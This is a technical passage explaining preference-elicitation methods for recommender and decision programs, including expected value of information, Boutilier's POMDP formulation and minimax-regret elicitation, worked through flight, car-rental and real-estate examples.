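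Their test used 51 utility functions elicited from pregnant women for an earlier study. The program learned its starting distribution from four-fifths of them and was tested on the rest, with the recorded utilities serving as answers to its questions. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015.

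The questions were also fairly easy. On average, the first was 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point and the second 0.21 away. The hardest judgments in a traditional interview are those close to that point, so the program avoids many of them.

These results are impressive for a model with 108 outcomes, but they come from simulated interviews in which nobody tired or answered incorrectly. Some results were also much worse than the average. In the worst case under the looser threshold, the recommendation lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the whole scale. The stopping rule limits the expected loss over the women who might have given the same answers, so someone unlike the women in the database can still get bad advice after two or three questions. Chajewska and her co-authors also had only 51 utility functions to learn from, so they had to ignore correlations in this test. A company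 launching a new product may have no database. One attraction of minimax regret is that it can be used in such cases, because it needs no probabilities over utility functions.

EVOI also takes a lot of computation. For every candidate question, the program must find the best decision after each possible answer. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes this as practical for small catalogs but generally intractable with millions of items. It proposes a method for questions in which the user picks a favorite from a few items. The method turns the choice of which items to show into a continuous optimization problem, which standard machine-learning software can solve.

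### When no single question helps

The EVOI in these examples is *myopic*, meaning that it is calculated as if the program will make its decision right after the next answer. Chajewska and colleagues knew that the full value of a question depends on the questions that could follow it, but considered that value intractable to compute. In 2002, Boutilier used a problem with seven outcomes and seven decisions to show how badly the myopic calculation can fail.

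Outcomes 1 to 6 form a circle. The user has two neighboring favorites, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities between 0 and 0.1. All six neighboring pairs are equally likely to be the favorites. Each of the first six decisions gives an even chance of two neighboring outcomes. The seventh always gives outcome 7, which has a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

With no questions, the safe choice has an expected utility of 0.75 and each of the others only 0.35. Suppose the program asks whether the user loves outcome 1. If the user says yes, the other favorite is equally likely to be outcome 2 or outcome 6, so the gamble on outcomes 1 and 2 has an expected utility of about 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, still below 0.75. If the user says no, the best gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5. The program would make the safe choice after either answer, so the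 question has an EVOI of zero. Every other question also has an EVOI of zero, so a myopic program asks no questions.

But one more question after the yes answer would identify the favorite pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. If users answer correctly, two or three questions are always enough to find the pair. Boutilier deducted 0.02 per question in this problem, so the deductions total at most 0.06, while the gain is 0.20.

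### Elicitation as a POMDP

To take later questions into account, Boutilier modelled the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The parts are:

- **Hidden state:** the user's utility function u, which stays the same throughout.
- **Belief state:** the program's current probability distribution P over utility functions.
- **Actions:** questions and final decisions. For each outcome i and each number l between 0 and 1, there is a bound query asking whether the utility of i is at least l. A final decision ends the conversation.
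- **Answers:** yes or no, with fixed probabilities of a wrong yes and a wrong no.
- **Rewards:** each question costs c, and a final decision d earns its expected utility under the user's true utility function.

The program can't see u, so it plans with P. Write V(P) for the best result it can expect from belief P onwards, including the cost of any further questions. Write Q for the value of one particular action followed by the best possible continuation. Then

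V(P) = the largest Q of any question or decision

Q_d(P) = EU(d, P) for a decision d

Q_i(l, P) = −c + γ × [Pr(yes) × V(P_yes) + Pr(no) × V(P_no)] for a question.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. V appears on both sides because each answer leads to a new belief, from which the program can ask again or decide. The myopic method replaces V on the right with the value of the best immediate decision.

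In the three-flight example, if γ = 1 and the question about A and B costs $10, asking is worth 292 − 10 = $282 and booking C immediately is worth $248, so the assistant asks. If the traveller were so impatient that the question cost $50, asking would be worth $242, and the assistant would book C. The assistant stops asking when a decision has a higher value than any question, so the model needs no separate stopping rule.

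The equations are hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and questions, so standard methods for POMDPs don't apply. Boutilier approximated the Q-values in advance by fitting a function to sample beliefs and questions, so that little computation would be needed during the conversation. The same solution could then also serve users with different starting distributions.

### Beliefs made of several pieces

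To store P compactly, Boutilier's experiments use a mixture of uniform distributions, each over a box that gives every utility a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a utility is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.7, and the user answers yes when asked whether it is at least 0.5. If answers are wrong 3% of the time, the lower range is still possible, so the program splits the box in two, with about 98.5% of the probability on the range from 0.5 to 0.7 and 1.5% on the range from 0.4 to 0.5.

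Each question can double the number of boxes, so ten questions could turn one box into 1,024. To limit this growth, the program discards boxes with very low probability. Boutilier describes but did not implement a more accurate method, which periodically fits a smaller mixture to the current one.

Approximating Q for every possible mixture would be far too much work. Boutilier therefore fits it only for single boxes and calculates the value for a mixture by averaging. For a final decision this is exact. If a belief gives weights α₁ and α₂ to components P₁ and P₂, then the expected utility of a decision is α₁ times its expected utility under P₁ plus α₂ times its expected utility under P₂. Boutilier's Proposition 1 extends this to questions:

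Q_i(l, α₁P₁ + α₂P₂) = α₁Q_i(l, P₁) + α₂Q_i(l, P₂).

The proof starts from the fact that, after a yes, the new belief is again a mixture of the two updated components, with each component's weight raised or lowered according to how strongly it predicted a yes. The proof then replaces the value V of this mixture with the weighted average of the components' values, and does the same for a no. The overall probabilities of yes and no cancel, and collecting the terms for each component gives the formula.

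The second step doesn't hold in general. V is the value of the best single action for the whole mixture, while the average uses the value of the best action for each component. *The Permutable POMDP* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) notes the standard result that the optimal value function of a POMDP is convex, so the value of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its components' values. Proposition 1 therefore gives an upper bound on a question's value, and the bound can be loose.

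The three flights illustrate the error if we treat the two utility functions as the two components. If the assistant knew which applied, it could get $300 or $280, an average of $292. If it may ask only one question and picks the useless one about paying $200 more for C, its best option afterwards is to book C, for a value of $248. But the formula values that question at $292 minus its cost, the same as the question about A and B. The formula does not distinguish a good question from a useless one when they differ only in how well they separate the components.

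### What the experiments measured

Boutilier tested the method on four problems. The smallest had four outcomes and six decisions. Four of the decisions each produced one particular outcome with probability 0.7, and the other two each gave two outcomes a probability of 0.4 apiece. Each question carried a penalty of 0.08, and answers were wrong 3% of the time. After a quick initial pass, the main computation took about 3.3 hours on a desktop computer of the time.

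The main measure was *Bellman error*, the gap between the two sides of the value equations when the program puts in its fitted values. It averaged about 2.5% over ten runs on the small problem. On a problem with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, Boutilier judged from one sample run that the fitted function did a reasonable job. Each update there took 0.57 seconds, so the 240,000 updates would have taken about 38 hours.

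A third problem involved an agent bidding for four goods in four separate markets. It could make a low, medium or high bid for each, which gave 3⁴ = 81 possible decisions. A high bid had an 85% chance of winning at a price of 0.10, while a low bid had a 20% chance of winning at a price of 0.02. The user could end up with any of 16 sets of goods, and each set had its own utility. The model could therefore represent a user who wanted two goods together but had no use for either alone, which a sum with one term per good cannot do.

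The new method could solve the problem with the circle of outcomes, which the myopic method could not. In one sample conversation, the answers showed that the user did not love outcomes 6, 4 or 3. Only the pair 1 and 2 remained, so the method chose the matching gamble. In another, it identified outcomes 5 and 6 with two questions.

These examples show that planning ahead can find useful questions that myopic EVOI misses, but not how often that matters in ordinary decisions. Bellman error measures how consistent the fitted values are with each other, but a low average doesn't guarantee good recommendations or short conversations. Boutilier left the systematic count of questions and the comparison with the myopic method to a longer version of the paper.

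Boutilier also reported that the program generally asked few questions but frequently got stuck in loops or asked "nonsensical queries". On some runs of the seven-outcome problem, it kept asking about one outcome after it had enough information to make the best decision. To prevent this, Boutilier allowed only questions for which both answers were reasonably likely. He attributed the problem to the rough approximation of the Q-values. Proposition 1 probably contributed too, since its values for further questions are too high and can be the same for useless questions as for useful ones.

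After the slow advance computation, choosing an action took a few hundredths of a second. Doshi and Roy later reduced the advance computation for a different kind of elicitation, identifying which of several commands a user wants. If playing a CD when the user wanted television is exactly as bad as the reverse, the right type of action depends only on the degree of uncertainty, and the solver can treat many beliefs as one. Flights lack this symmetry because the wrong ticket may be nearly as good as the right one or far worse.

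### One number for every outcome

All four of Boutilier's experiments used unstructured utility functions, with a separate number for each outcome. The largest had 20 outcomes, while even the small flight problem has 225. For each outcome the program could ask about, Boutilier fitted a quadratic function whose inputs were the lower and upper limits of every unknown utility, plus the threshold in the question. Each function would have about 100,000 coefficients for the 223 unknowns of the full flight table, compared with 300 for the 11 unknowns of the additive model.

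Boutilier observed that the results apply equally when u stands for the parameters of a more compact model, but left additive models, a natural next step, to later work. These experiments therefore don't show how well the method would work with additive models. Chajewska and her co-authors similarly noted that, in prenatal testing, splitting the utility function into a sum of smaller terms would reduce the 108 numbers to 27. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) combined structured utilities with questions chosen by EVOI on a problem with 26 attributes, but they went back to looking only one question ahead.

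Boutilier's list of extensions also included a program that uses the answers to maximize its owner's profit instead of the user's utility. A shop, for example, could ask about preferences to predict what a customer will buy. The customer would then have a reason to hide those preferences, and the program could no longer treat wrong answers as random mistakes.

### Averaging over utility functions

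Both the myopic method and the POMDP average a decision's expected utility over the utility functions the person might have. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) examines when this double average makes sense. A utility function's scale is arbitrary, but rescaling one candidate function can change the average.

Multiplying the utilities of travellers with a meeting by ten changes their column in the flight table to 1,000, 2,800 and 2,300, but doesn't change any of their choices. The averages become 580 for A, 1,192 for B and 1,076 for C, so the assistant books B instead of C. Nobody would make this change if the values were in dollars, because both columns would share a unit, but utilities from standard gambles have no common unit.

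For the average to make sense, Boutilier requires all the candidate utility functions to share the same best and worst outcomes, with the same utility for each, such as 1 and 0. Every other outcome's utility is then the probability of getting the best outcome in an equally desirable gamble between the best and the worst. If a flight has a utility of 0.9 under one function and 0.4 under another, and the two functions are equally likely, the average of 0.65 means that the flight is equivalent to a gamble with an overall 65% chance of the best trip and a 35% chance of the worst.

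The condition is reasonable for the four flight attributes, since almost everybody would agree on the best and worst levels of class, connections, duration and delay. It fails if the assistant adds departure time, because some people prefer to leave at dawn and others after lunch. One solution is to measure every outcome against two that all users would rank best and worst. Chajewska and her co-authors describe standard-gamble interviews as starting from two such outcomes. Boutilier's seven-outcome problem also needs them, because the best outcome differs between candidate utility functions.

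Different people's utilities can share the same two endpoints and still not be on a common scale. Setting the distance between the endpoints to 1 under every candidate function assumes that the difference between them matters equally under each function when they are averaged, and answers to standard gambles can't show whether that is right.

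## Minimax regret for partly known utility functions, 2001–2006

Without a database like the one for prenatal testing, a company has to make up the probabilities that the average rule needs. Boutilier and colleagues thought it was often very difficult to find reasonable probabilities for a wide range of users. Rough limits on how much a user values something are easier to get. A traveller may not know how common their tastes are but still be sure that a non-stop flight is worth between $60 and $160 extra.

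Boutilier and his co-authors also worried that a method with good average results could still give an individual user a terrible booking. This had already caused friction with procurement clients, who did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds of doing so were low. They wanted a guaranteed limit on how much more they could have saved by answering further questions.

Alongside the probabilistic work, Boutilier developed methods that keep only a *feasible utility set*, which contains every utility function consistent with the answers so far. These methods do not treat any function in the set as more likely than another.

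### Earlier methods that kept a set

Decision analysts had been keeping such sets since the early 1980s. White, Sage and Dozono (1984), in *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty*, described each score and each trade-off weight by the set of values it might have. This approach became known as ISMAUT, short for imprecisely specified multiattribute utility theory. Sage and White (1984), in *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support*, presented ARIADNE, a program they developed for the US Office of Naval Research using the same idea. A user could specify that a weight lay between 0.2 and 0.4, or that one weight was at least twice another. The user could also rank a few options as wholes, and the program would calculate which weights fit that ranking.

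ARIADNE then looked for dominance. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good under every utility function in the set and better under at least one. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* studies the same test for additive functions with unknown scaling constants. It also studies *potential optimality*. An option is potentially optimal if it is the best under at least one function in the set.

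These tests remove bad options but usually leave several others. Sage and White acknowledge this and leave it to the user to keep adjusting the inputs until one option remains. The method therefore doesn't help an assistant choose among the remaining options when it has to book a ticket immediately. Wang and Boutilier (2003) say in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* that the ISMAUT researchers had also paid little attention to which question to ask next.

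Marketing researchers had worked on how to choose questions for conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value product features from their choices among products. In the polyhedral version, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues at MIT described in 2003, each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the next question is chosen to shrink the remaining set. But a smaller set doesn't necessarily make the decision safer. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a program using this approach alone can waste questions on weights that matter only for products nobody can buy.

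### Three definitions

*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) was the first paper in this line of work to use minimax regret, a decision rule that gives a recommendation at any point in the elicitation. The American statistician Leonard Savage had proposed the rule in the 1950s for decisions in which the state of the world is uncertain. *UCP-Networks* applied it to uncertainty about the user's utility function.

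Write U for the feasible utility set. The *pairwise regret* of choosing x when x′ was available is the most that the user could lose by it:

R(x, x′) = the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) for any u in U.

The *maximum regret* of x is its pairwise regret against the worst rival:

MR(x) = the largest R(x, x′) for any available x′.

*Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret among the available options, and the program recommends the option that achieves it. If the options are lotteries, expected utility replaces u. The calculation is like a game in which the program books a flight, and an adversary then picks the traveller's utility function from the set and the flight the program should have booked, to make the loss as large as possible.

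For the three flights in the previous section, the maximum regrets are $180 for A, $180 for B and $50 for C, so the program books C. The average rule and *maximin*, which picks the option with the highest worst-case value, also choose C. The rules disagree in the next example, a weekend with different fares and schedules when eight in ten travellers are on holiday.

| Flight | On holiday | With a meeting | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
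|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $0 | **$400** | $0 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $300 | $300 | **$300** | $200 |
| C | $400 | $200 | $360 | $200 | **$100** |

A traveller with a meeting loses $300 by taking A instead of B, and a holidaymaker loses $200 by taking B instead of A. Either kind of traveller loses $100 by taking C. The average rule therefore chooses A, maximin chooses B and minimax regret chooses C. No flight dominates another, so an ISMAUT program would keep all three. A program that kept only potentially optimal flights would drop C, since neither kind of traveller likes it best.

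Choosing flight C instead of A leaves travellers $40 worse off on average but cuts the largest possible loss from $300 to $100. Whether that is a good trade depends on how far one trusts the figure of eight in ten travellers being on holiday. If fewer than two-thirds were, C would also be better on average.

Maximin is harder to defend in this setting. Suppose the meeting is important enough that every flight is worth $500 more to the people attending it. Their values for A, B and C become $500, $800 and $700, and the worst cases become $500, $300 and $400. Maximin now switches from B to A, although no traveller compares the flights differently. Regret depends only on differences between flights, so every regret in the table stays the same.

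### What additivity buys

Under additive independence, the difference in utility between two options is a sum of one difference per attribute. If the program has a separate lower and upper limit for the worth of each level, the adversary can make each difference as bad as possible on its own. Pairwise regret is then also a sum with one term per attribute:

R(x, x′) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

Each rᵢ is the upper limit for the rival's level minus the lower limit for the chosen level, unless the two levels are the same. In that case rᵢ is zero, because the user gets that level's value either way.

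Suppose a traveller values business class at $100 to $300 more than coach, and a non-stop flight at $60 to $160 more than one with a connection. Three tickets are on sale:

- Non-stop: coach, no connections, $400
- Business: business class, one connection, $550
- Budget: coach, one connection, $300

| Ticket booked | Rival | Class | Connections | Fare | Pairwise regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
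| Non-stop | Business | +300 | −60 | −150 | $90 |
| Non-stop | Budget | 0 | −60 | +100 | $40 |
| Business | Non-stop | −100 | +160 | +150 | $210 |
| Business | Budget | −100 | 0 | +250 | $150 |
| Budget | Non-stop | 0 | +160 | −100 | $60 |
| Budget | Business | +300 | 0 | −250 | $50 |

The maximum regrets are $90, $210 and $60, so the program recommends the budget ticket. No other ticket could be more than $60 better, even though neither feature's value is known to within $100.

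Suppose the traveller also values punctuality at somewhere between $100 and $500, and all three flights always land on time. Punctuality then adds zero to every row of the table, because its value cancels when two tickets are compared. A program that stored only a single interval for each whole ticket would miss this cancellation. It would compare the highest possible value of one ticket with the lowest possible value of another, as if the traveller could value punctuality at $500 on one flight and $100 on the next. Every regret in the table would rise by $400, and the promise for the budget ticket would go from $60 to a fairly useless $460.

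The same reasoning covers uncertain delays, because under additive independence only the probability of each attribute level matters. If the rival flight is on time 15 percentage points more often, punctuality adds at most 0.15 × $500 = $75 to the regret. If the rival is on time 15 points less often, punctuality reduces the regret by at least $15. If the probabilities are equal, punctuality has no effect on the regret.

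Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields (2004), in *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions*, used an additive model for companies that choose among suppliers' bids. The buyer's utility is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of suppliers or their record of delivering on time, minus the total cost. In the researchers' experience, buyers would often give loose limits for the weights but wouldn't commit to exact numbers, partly because the finance chief, the marketing staff and the plant managers wanted different things and had not yet agreed. Given these limits, the adversary maximizes regret by setting a weight to its upper limit if the rival allocation has more of that feature, and to its lower limit if it has less.

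Some answers link the unknown numbers instead of limiting each one separately. Suppose the traveller in the example says they prefer the business ticket to the non-stop one. Business class must then be worth at least $150 more than a non-stop flight. The business ticket can no longer be worse than the non-stop ticket, and its regret against the budget ticket falls to $40, because business class is now worth at least $60 + $150 = $210. The budget ticket's maximum regret is $50, so the program switches to recommending the business ticket.

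A program that only tightened the separate limits would still allow business class to be worth as little as $210 while a non-stop flight was worth as much as $150, a combination that the traveller's answer rules out. It would then calculate a regret of $90 for the business ticket and keep recommending the budget one.

### Sixty-two billion cars

With three tickets, the regret for every pair is easy to work out. Wang and Boutilier did the same for small problems by solving one *linear program* (an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) for each ordered pair of decisions. This is practical for 20 flights or 81 combinations of bids, but the car-rental problem has 62 billion configurations, and therefore nearly 4 × 10²¹ pairs.

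*Constraint-based Optimization with the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2003) avoids the list of pairs by writing the problem as an *integer program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the additive case, each level of each attribute has a variable that is 1 if the recommended car has that level and 0 if it doesn't. Constraints rule out cars that don't exist, such as a luxury sedan with a four-cylinder engine. Another variable, M, is the car's maximum regret. The solver looks for the car with the smallest M, subject to a constraint for each possible rival that M be at least as large as the car's regret against that rival. Because regret is a sum of separate terms, each of these constraints is linear.

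That still leaves one constraint per rival, or up to 62 billion of them. Hardly any affect the answer, so the program uses *constraint generation* to find the ones that do:

1. Start a list of rivals with any one available option.
2. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret against the rivals on the list. Call that regret m.
3. Search all the options for the rival that makes this choice look worst. Call the regret against it r.
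4. If r equals m, stop. Otherwise, add the new rival to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose the list for the three tickets starts with the business ticket. The best choice against that one rival is the business ticket itself, with m = 0. Its worst rival is the non-stop ticket, with r = $210, so the program adds the non-stop ticket to the list. Against both rivals, the best choice is the budget ticket, with m = $60. Its worst rival overall is the non-stop ticket, with r = $60, equal to m, so the search ends without the program adding the budget ticket to the list.

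The savings are much larger on big problems, where the program generated a tiny fraction of the constraints. In their 2006 article, Boutilier and colleagues report that it found the best recommendation for the car-rental problem with 63 constraints in 15 seconds. For a real-estate problem with 20 attributes and 47,775,744 configurations, it needed seven constraints and about half a second. The 2003 paper reported seven constraints for each problem, with times of 40 seconds for car rental and two seconds for real estate. The researchers set the utility limits by hand each time, which could account for the different results. In both problems, the utility function was a sum over small groups of attributes instead of single ones, so the method is not restricted to purely additive preferences.

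Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields had similar results in procurement. Most of their 100 simulated auctions, each with 50 items and 500 bids, took three or four rounds, and the number of rounds barely changed between auctions with 10 and 50 items. Each round was slow, though, because it involved solving two allocation problems, each taking about 19 seconds on average.

The number of constraints understates the difficulty. On random problems, it rose only from seven with 10 attributes to 47 with 30, but the running time grew exponentially. If a user is waiting, the program can stop early and still bracket the true minimax regret, since m is never above it and r is never below it. In one car-rental run that took 57 constraints and about 25 seconds, the first 30 constraints took nine seconds. The program can also save time after each new answer from the user by starting from the rivals it has already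 found.

Answers that tie several unknowns together make each search harder, because finding the worst rival then involves multiplying two unknowns, the rival's level and what that level is worth. Boutilier and colleagues replace the product with an extra variable so that standard software can still solve the problem.

Some problems are too hard for this approach even when the preferences are fully known. In *RIGA*, Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) use regret to help choose a route through hundreds of cities that trades off several kinds of cost. Their program generates new sets of weights with a genetic algorithm, finds a good route for each, and uses regret to choose questions that separate the routes in the current batch. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the program no longer searches over every possible rival route.

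### Objections to the rule

Savage himself could not offer what he called a "categorical" defense of minimax regret. One complaint about the rule comes from its name. Economists had used "regret theory" to explain why people who expect to feel regret depart from expected utility, and that theory has its own paradoxes. Boutilier and colleagues give what seems a fair answer, that their rule has nothing to do with feelings. It measures how much utility the user could lose because the program has incomplete information about their preferences, as it always will.

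A more serious problem is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that the program doesn't choose. Suppose the airline adds flight D to the holiday-weekend table, worth $100 to a holidaymaker and $450 to someone with a meeting. The maximum regret of C rises from $100 to $250, because a traveller with a meeting could have taken D. The maximum regret of B stays at $200. The program now books B instead of C, although the value of B and C to each traveller hasn't changed. The average rule doesn't have this problem, because adding a flight doesn't change any other flight's average.

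Boutilier and his co-authors listed this defect in 2006 but did not answer it directly. Part of it follows from the guarantee, since a limit on how much better the traveller could have done has to depend on what else was on sale, and D does make choosing C a worse mistake. The defect is more troubling if whoever lists the options has a stake in the result, since an airline could steer the program towards B by listing D. Asking more questions reduces the problem. Once an option's maximum regret reaches zero, it is the best one under every utility function still in the set, and only an option that might be better can displace it.

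Minimax regret is sensitive to scale, as Boutilier (2003) found the average to be, so it also needs a common scale. If we multiply the meeting column of the holiday-weekend table by ten, the maximum regrets become $3,000, $200 and $1,000, and the program again switches from C to B.

The most common objection to minimax regret is that it is too cautious, because it guards against an adversary when the user is an ordinary customer. The reply is that the worst case rarely happens and that questions soon reduce the possible loss. In Wang and Boutilier's simulations of a bidder in three auctions, the average guaranteed limit on loss took about 20 questions to fall below 10% of the utility scale, but the actual loss was below 10% after five. In the procurement simulations, actual losses were also well below the guaranteed limit.

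These results show that the guarantee overstates the likely loss, but not that minimax regret makes better recommendations than the average rule would have made after the same answers. Wang and Boutilier drew their simulated bidders' utilities evenly from the whole range, and a program given this distribution could not have done better, on average, than by following the average rule. Before any questions are asked, the caution of minimax regret leads to a real expected loss, like the $40 in the holiday-weekend example. This loss shrinks as the answers come in, because no distribution over the remaining utility functions can produce an expected loss above the maximum regret.

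A Bayesian would add that a program with no data might as well start from its designer's best guess. Boutilier and colleagues answer that distributions over something as complex as a utility function are hard to represent and force the program to approximate, which undermines the theoretical case for using them. Later methods, such as the gradient-based one for large catalogs, have weakened this argument since 2006. The argument about guarantees has weakened less, because a good average still doesn't limit how much one person can lose.

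But the guarantee holds only if the limits are right. If a traveller says that business class is worth at most $300 and later finds that it is worth $500, the budget ticket could leave them $250 worse off, instead of the guaranteed maximum of $60. A strict limit that is wrong permanently rules out the true utility function, whereas a Bayesian program that allows for wrong answers could recover as it receives more answers.

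Wang and Boutilier's program uses a rough probability distribution over utility functions only to choose questions, and makes its recommendation by minimax regret. If the distribution is wrong, the user may have to answer more questions, but the guarantee on worst-case regret still holds. They tested the program on a Toronto to San Francisco booking problem with simulated travellers whose utilities clustered tightly. Regret fell quickly even when the program wrongly assumed that the utilities were spread evenly, and it fell faster when the program used a rough approximation of the true distribution.

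## How the number of questions grows with the number of attributes

Minimax regret may be too high to accept before the first question, and the number of questions needed to lower it depends heavily on additive independence. In *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2005) gave a bound for a very simple way of choosing questions. In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues published the full proof and tests of other strategies that need far fewer questions in practice.

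All of these strategies use local bound queries. If utilities are in dollars, a query can be as simple as "Is a non-stop flight worth more than $110 extra to you?"

### Halve largest gap

A level's *gap* is the distance between its upper and lower limits. In the *halve largest gap* strategy, each question is about the level with the largest gap and has its threshold in the middle of that gap, so either answer halves it.

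Let n be the number of level values the program has to learn, counted over all the attributes. Let m be the total uncertainty, which is the largest gap in each attribute, added up over the attributes. The bound says that minimax regret is at most ε after

n log₂(m/ε)

questions. The proof first shows that regret can never be larger than m:

1. Set every level to its upper limit and find the available option with the highest total. Call it the optimistic option.
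2. No rival can be worth more than this total, whatever the user's true utility function is.
3. The optimistic option is worth at least the sum of its lower limits. The most the user can lose by taking it is therefore the sum of the gaps of its levels, one per attribute.
4. That sum is at most m. Minimax regret is no larger than the maximum regret of any one option, so it is at most m too.

The other half of the proof shows that n questions cut m in half. Suppose all the gaps start equal. Once the program has halved one gap, it doesn't ask about that level again until it has halved all the others. A full pass therefore takes n questions and halves every gap, which halves m. After k passes, the total uncertainty is m/2ᵏ, which reaches ε when k = log₂(m/ε).

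The argument also works if the largest initial gap is no more than twice the smallest. The published proposition doesn't include this condition, and without it the bound can fail. Suppose one attribute has five levels, each uncertain by 1, and another has two levels, each uncertain by 0.4. Then n = 7 and m = 1.4, so by the formula the regret should be at most 0.7 after seven questions. The program uses the first five questions to cut the first attribute's gaps to 0.5. These are still larger than 0.4, so it uses the other two questions on the same attribute. If all the answers are no, three levels of the first attribute still have a gap of 0.5, the second attribute's gaps are still 0.4, and the regret is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A program that goes through all the levels in a fixed order avoids this problem because it halves m on every pass, however uneven the gaps are.

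### Is the bound tight?

When utilities are additive and every combination of levels is on sale, the halve-largest-gap method can't do better than the bound at the end of a pass. Suppose the initial bounds on every level's worth are 0 and g, and the user answers no to every question. After k passes, the bounds are 0 and g/2ᵏ, so whichever level the program picks for an attribute might be worth 0 while another is worth g/2ᵏ.

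Because utility is additive, the adversary can choose this worst case for each attribute separately, and without feasibility constraints the rival that combines all the better levels is always available. With N attributes, the regret is exactly N × g/2ᵏ, or m/2ᵏ, which stays above zero however many questions the user answers.

The 2005 paper also claims that no strategy can reduce regret faster in the worst case. This example doesn't establish that, and the claim seems too strong. Suppose an attribute has two levels, each worth between 0 and g, and the user is asked whether the first is worth at least g/2. If the answer is yes, choosing the first level limits the regret to g/2, since the second can be at most g/2 better. If the answer is no, choosing the second has the same limit, since the first is worth at most g/2. One question therefore halves the regret for that attribute, and N questions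 halve it for N such attributes, whereas the formula allows 2N.

### From 10 attributes to 20

Suppose a problem has ten attributes with four levels each, the total uncertainty is 1, and the target regret is 0.05. An additive model has 40 level values, so the formula gives 40 × log₂(20) ≈ 173 questions. But the proof's guarantee applies only to whole passes, and four passes reduce the total uncertainty only to 0.0625, so guaranteeing the target takes five passes, or 200 questions. At ten seconds per question, that takes about half an hour.

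Without additivity, each of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes has its own utility, and the formula gives 4.5 million questions. At the same pace, the user would need almost a year and a half to answer them all without stopping.

For the flights, which have 16 levels and 225 outcomes, the same calculation gives 70 questions with additivity and 973 without.

How the number of questions changes with more attributes depends on whether each new attribute adds to the total uncertainty. The table shows both cases, again with four levels per attribute and a target of 0.05.

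| Attributes | Level values | Questions if total uncertainty stays at 1 | Questions if each attribute adds 0.1 | Questions with a separate utility for each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 173 | 173 | 4.5 million |
| 20 | 80 | 346 | 426 | 4.8 trillion |
| 40 | 160 | 692 | 1,012 | about 5 × 10²⁴ |

For 20 attributes, the guaranteed figures in whole passes are 400 and 480.

With N attributes of k levels each, n is kN. If m is fixed, the bound on the number of questions is kN log₂(m/ε), which grows in proportion to N. If each attribute adds uncertainty g, then m = gN and the bound becomes kN log₂(gN/ε), which grows like N log N. Doubling the number of attributes doubles the length of each pass in both cases and adds one more pass in the second.

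The first case applies when utilities are on a scale from 0 to 1, where the scaling constants add up to 1 and any weight given to a new attribute comes from the others. The second applies when utilities are in dollars. For example, if a booking site adds seat choice, which travellers might value at anything from $0 to $50, the total uncertainty rises by $50 while the acceptable loss on a ticket probably stays the same.

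In either case, the difference between the two additive columns is small compared with the last column, where adding ten attributes multiplies the number of questions by about a million.

### Asking only about options that matter

The halve largest gap strategy does not account for which options are available. Suppose a traveller values first class at between $200 and $1,000 more than coach, but no airline on the route has a first-class cabin. This $800 gap is the largest, so the program asks about first class at least twice before asking about anything the traveller can buy.

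The *current solution* strategy avoids this by considering only two options, the one the program would recommend now and the rival that makes this recommendation look worst. It asks about the level in these two options with the largest gap, again at the midpoint.

The three tickets from the previous section show the difference. Business class is worth an extra $100 to $300, and a non-stop flight is worth an extra $60 to $160. The program recommends the budget ticket, which has a regret of $60 compared with the non-stop ticket.

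- Halve largest gap asks whether business class is worth at least $200 extra. A yes leaves the regret at $60. After a no, the program recommends the non-stop ticket, with a regret of $40.
- Current solution asks whether a non-stop flight is worth at least $110 extra. After a no, the budget ticket's regret falls to $50. After a yes, the program recommends the non-stop ticket, with a regret of $40.

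In this example the second question helps whatever the answer is, but that isn't always so. If an answer raises the lower limit on a level of the recommended option, or lowers the upper limit on a level of its rival, the recommendation's regret against that rival falls. The opposite answers leave that regret unchanged, although the program may find a better recommendation, as it did here after the yes answer. Boutilier and his co-authors prove no bound for this strategy. As stated, their rule can also pick a level that both options share, although its value cancels when the two are compared. A program could skip those levels.

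Finding the current recommendation and its worst rival requires solving the full minimax problem after every answer. The *optimistic-pessimistic* strategy is an approximation that takes less computation. It finds the best available option with every level at its upper limit and the best with every level at its lower limit, then asks about the level in either option with the largest gap between its limits. For the three tickets, the optimistic choice is the non-stop ticket and the pessimistic choice is the budget one, so the program asks the same question about non-stop flights without calculating any regrets.

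Both strategies can finish with fewer questions than the bound because the bound covers the worst case, in which every combination is available and every difference in utility matters. Real catalogs offer fewer combinations, and the program can rule out many options early without measuring exactly how much worse they are.

### Cars and houses

Boutilier and colleagues tested the strategies on the car-rental and real-estate problems, averaging the results of 45 trials for each. They drew a utility function at random within the initial limits and used it to answer the program's questions. They reported regret as a percentage of the highest utility.

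| | Car rental | Real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 26 | 20 |
| Possible configurations | 62 billion | 48 million |
| Regret before any questions | 18% | 40% |
| Regret afterwards | under 2% after 80 questions, almost 0 after 160 | under 5% after about 120 questions |
| Computing time per question, current solution | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |
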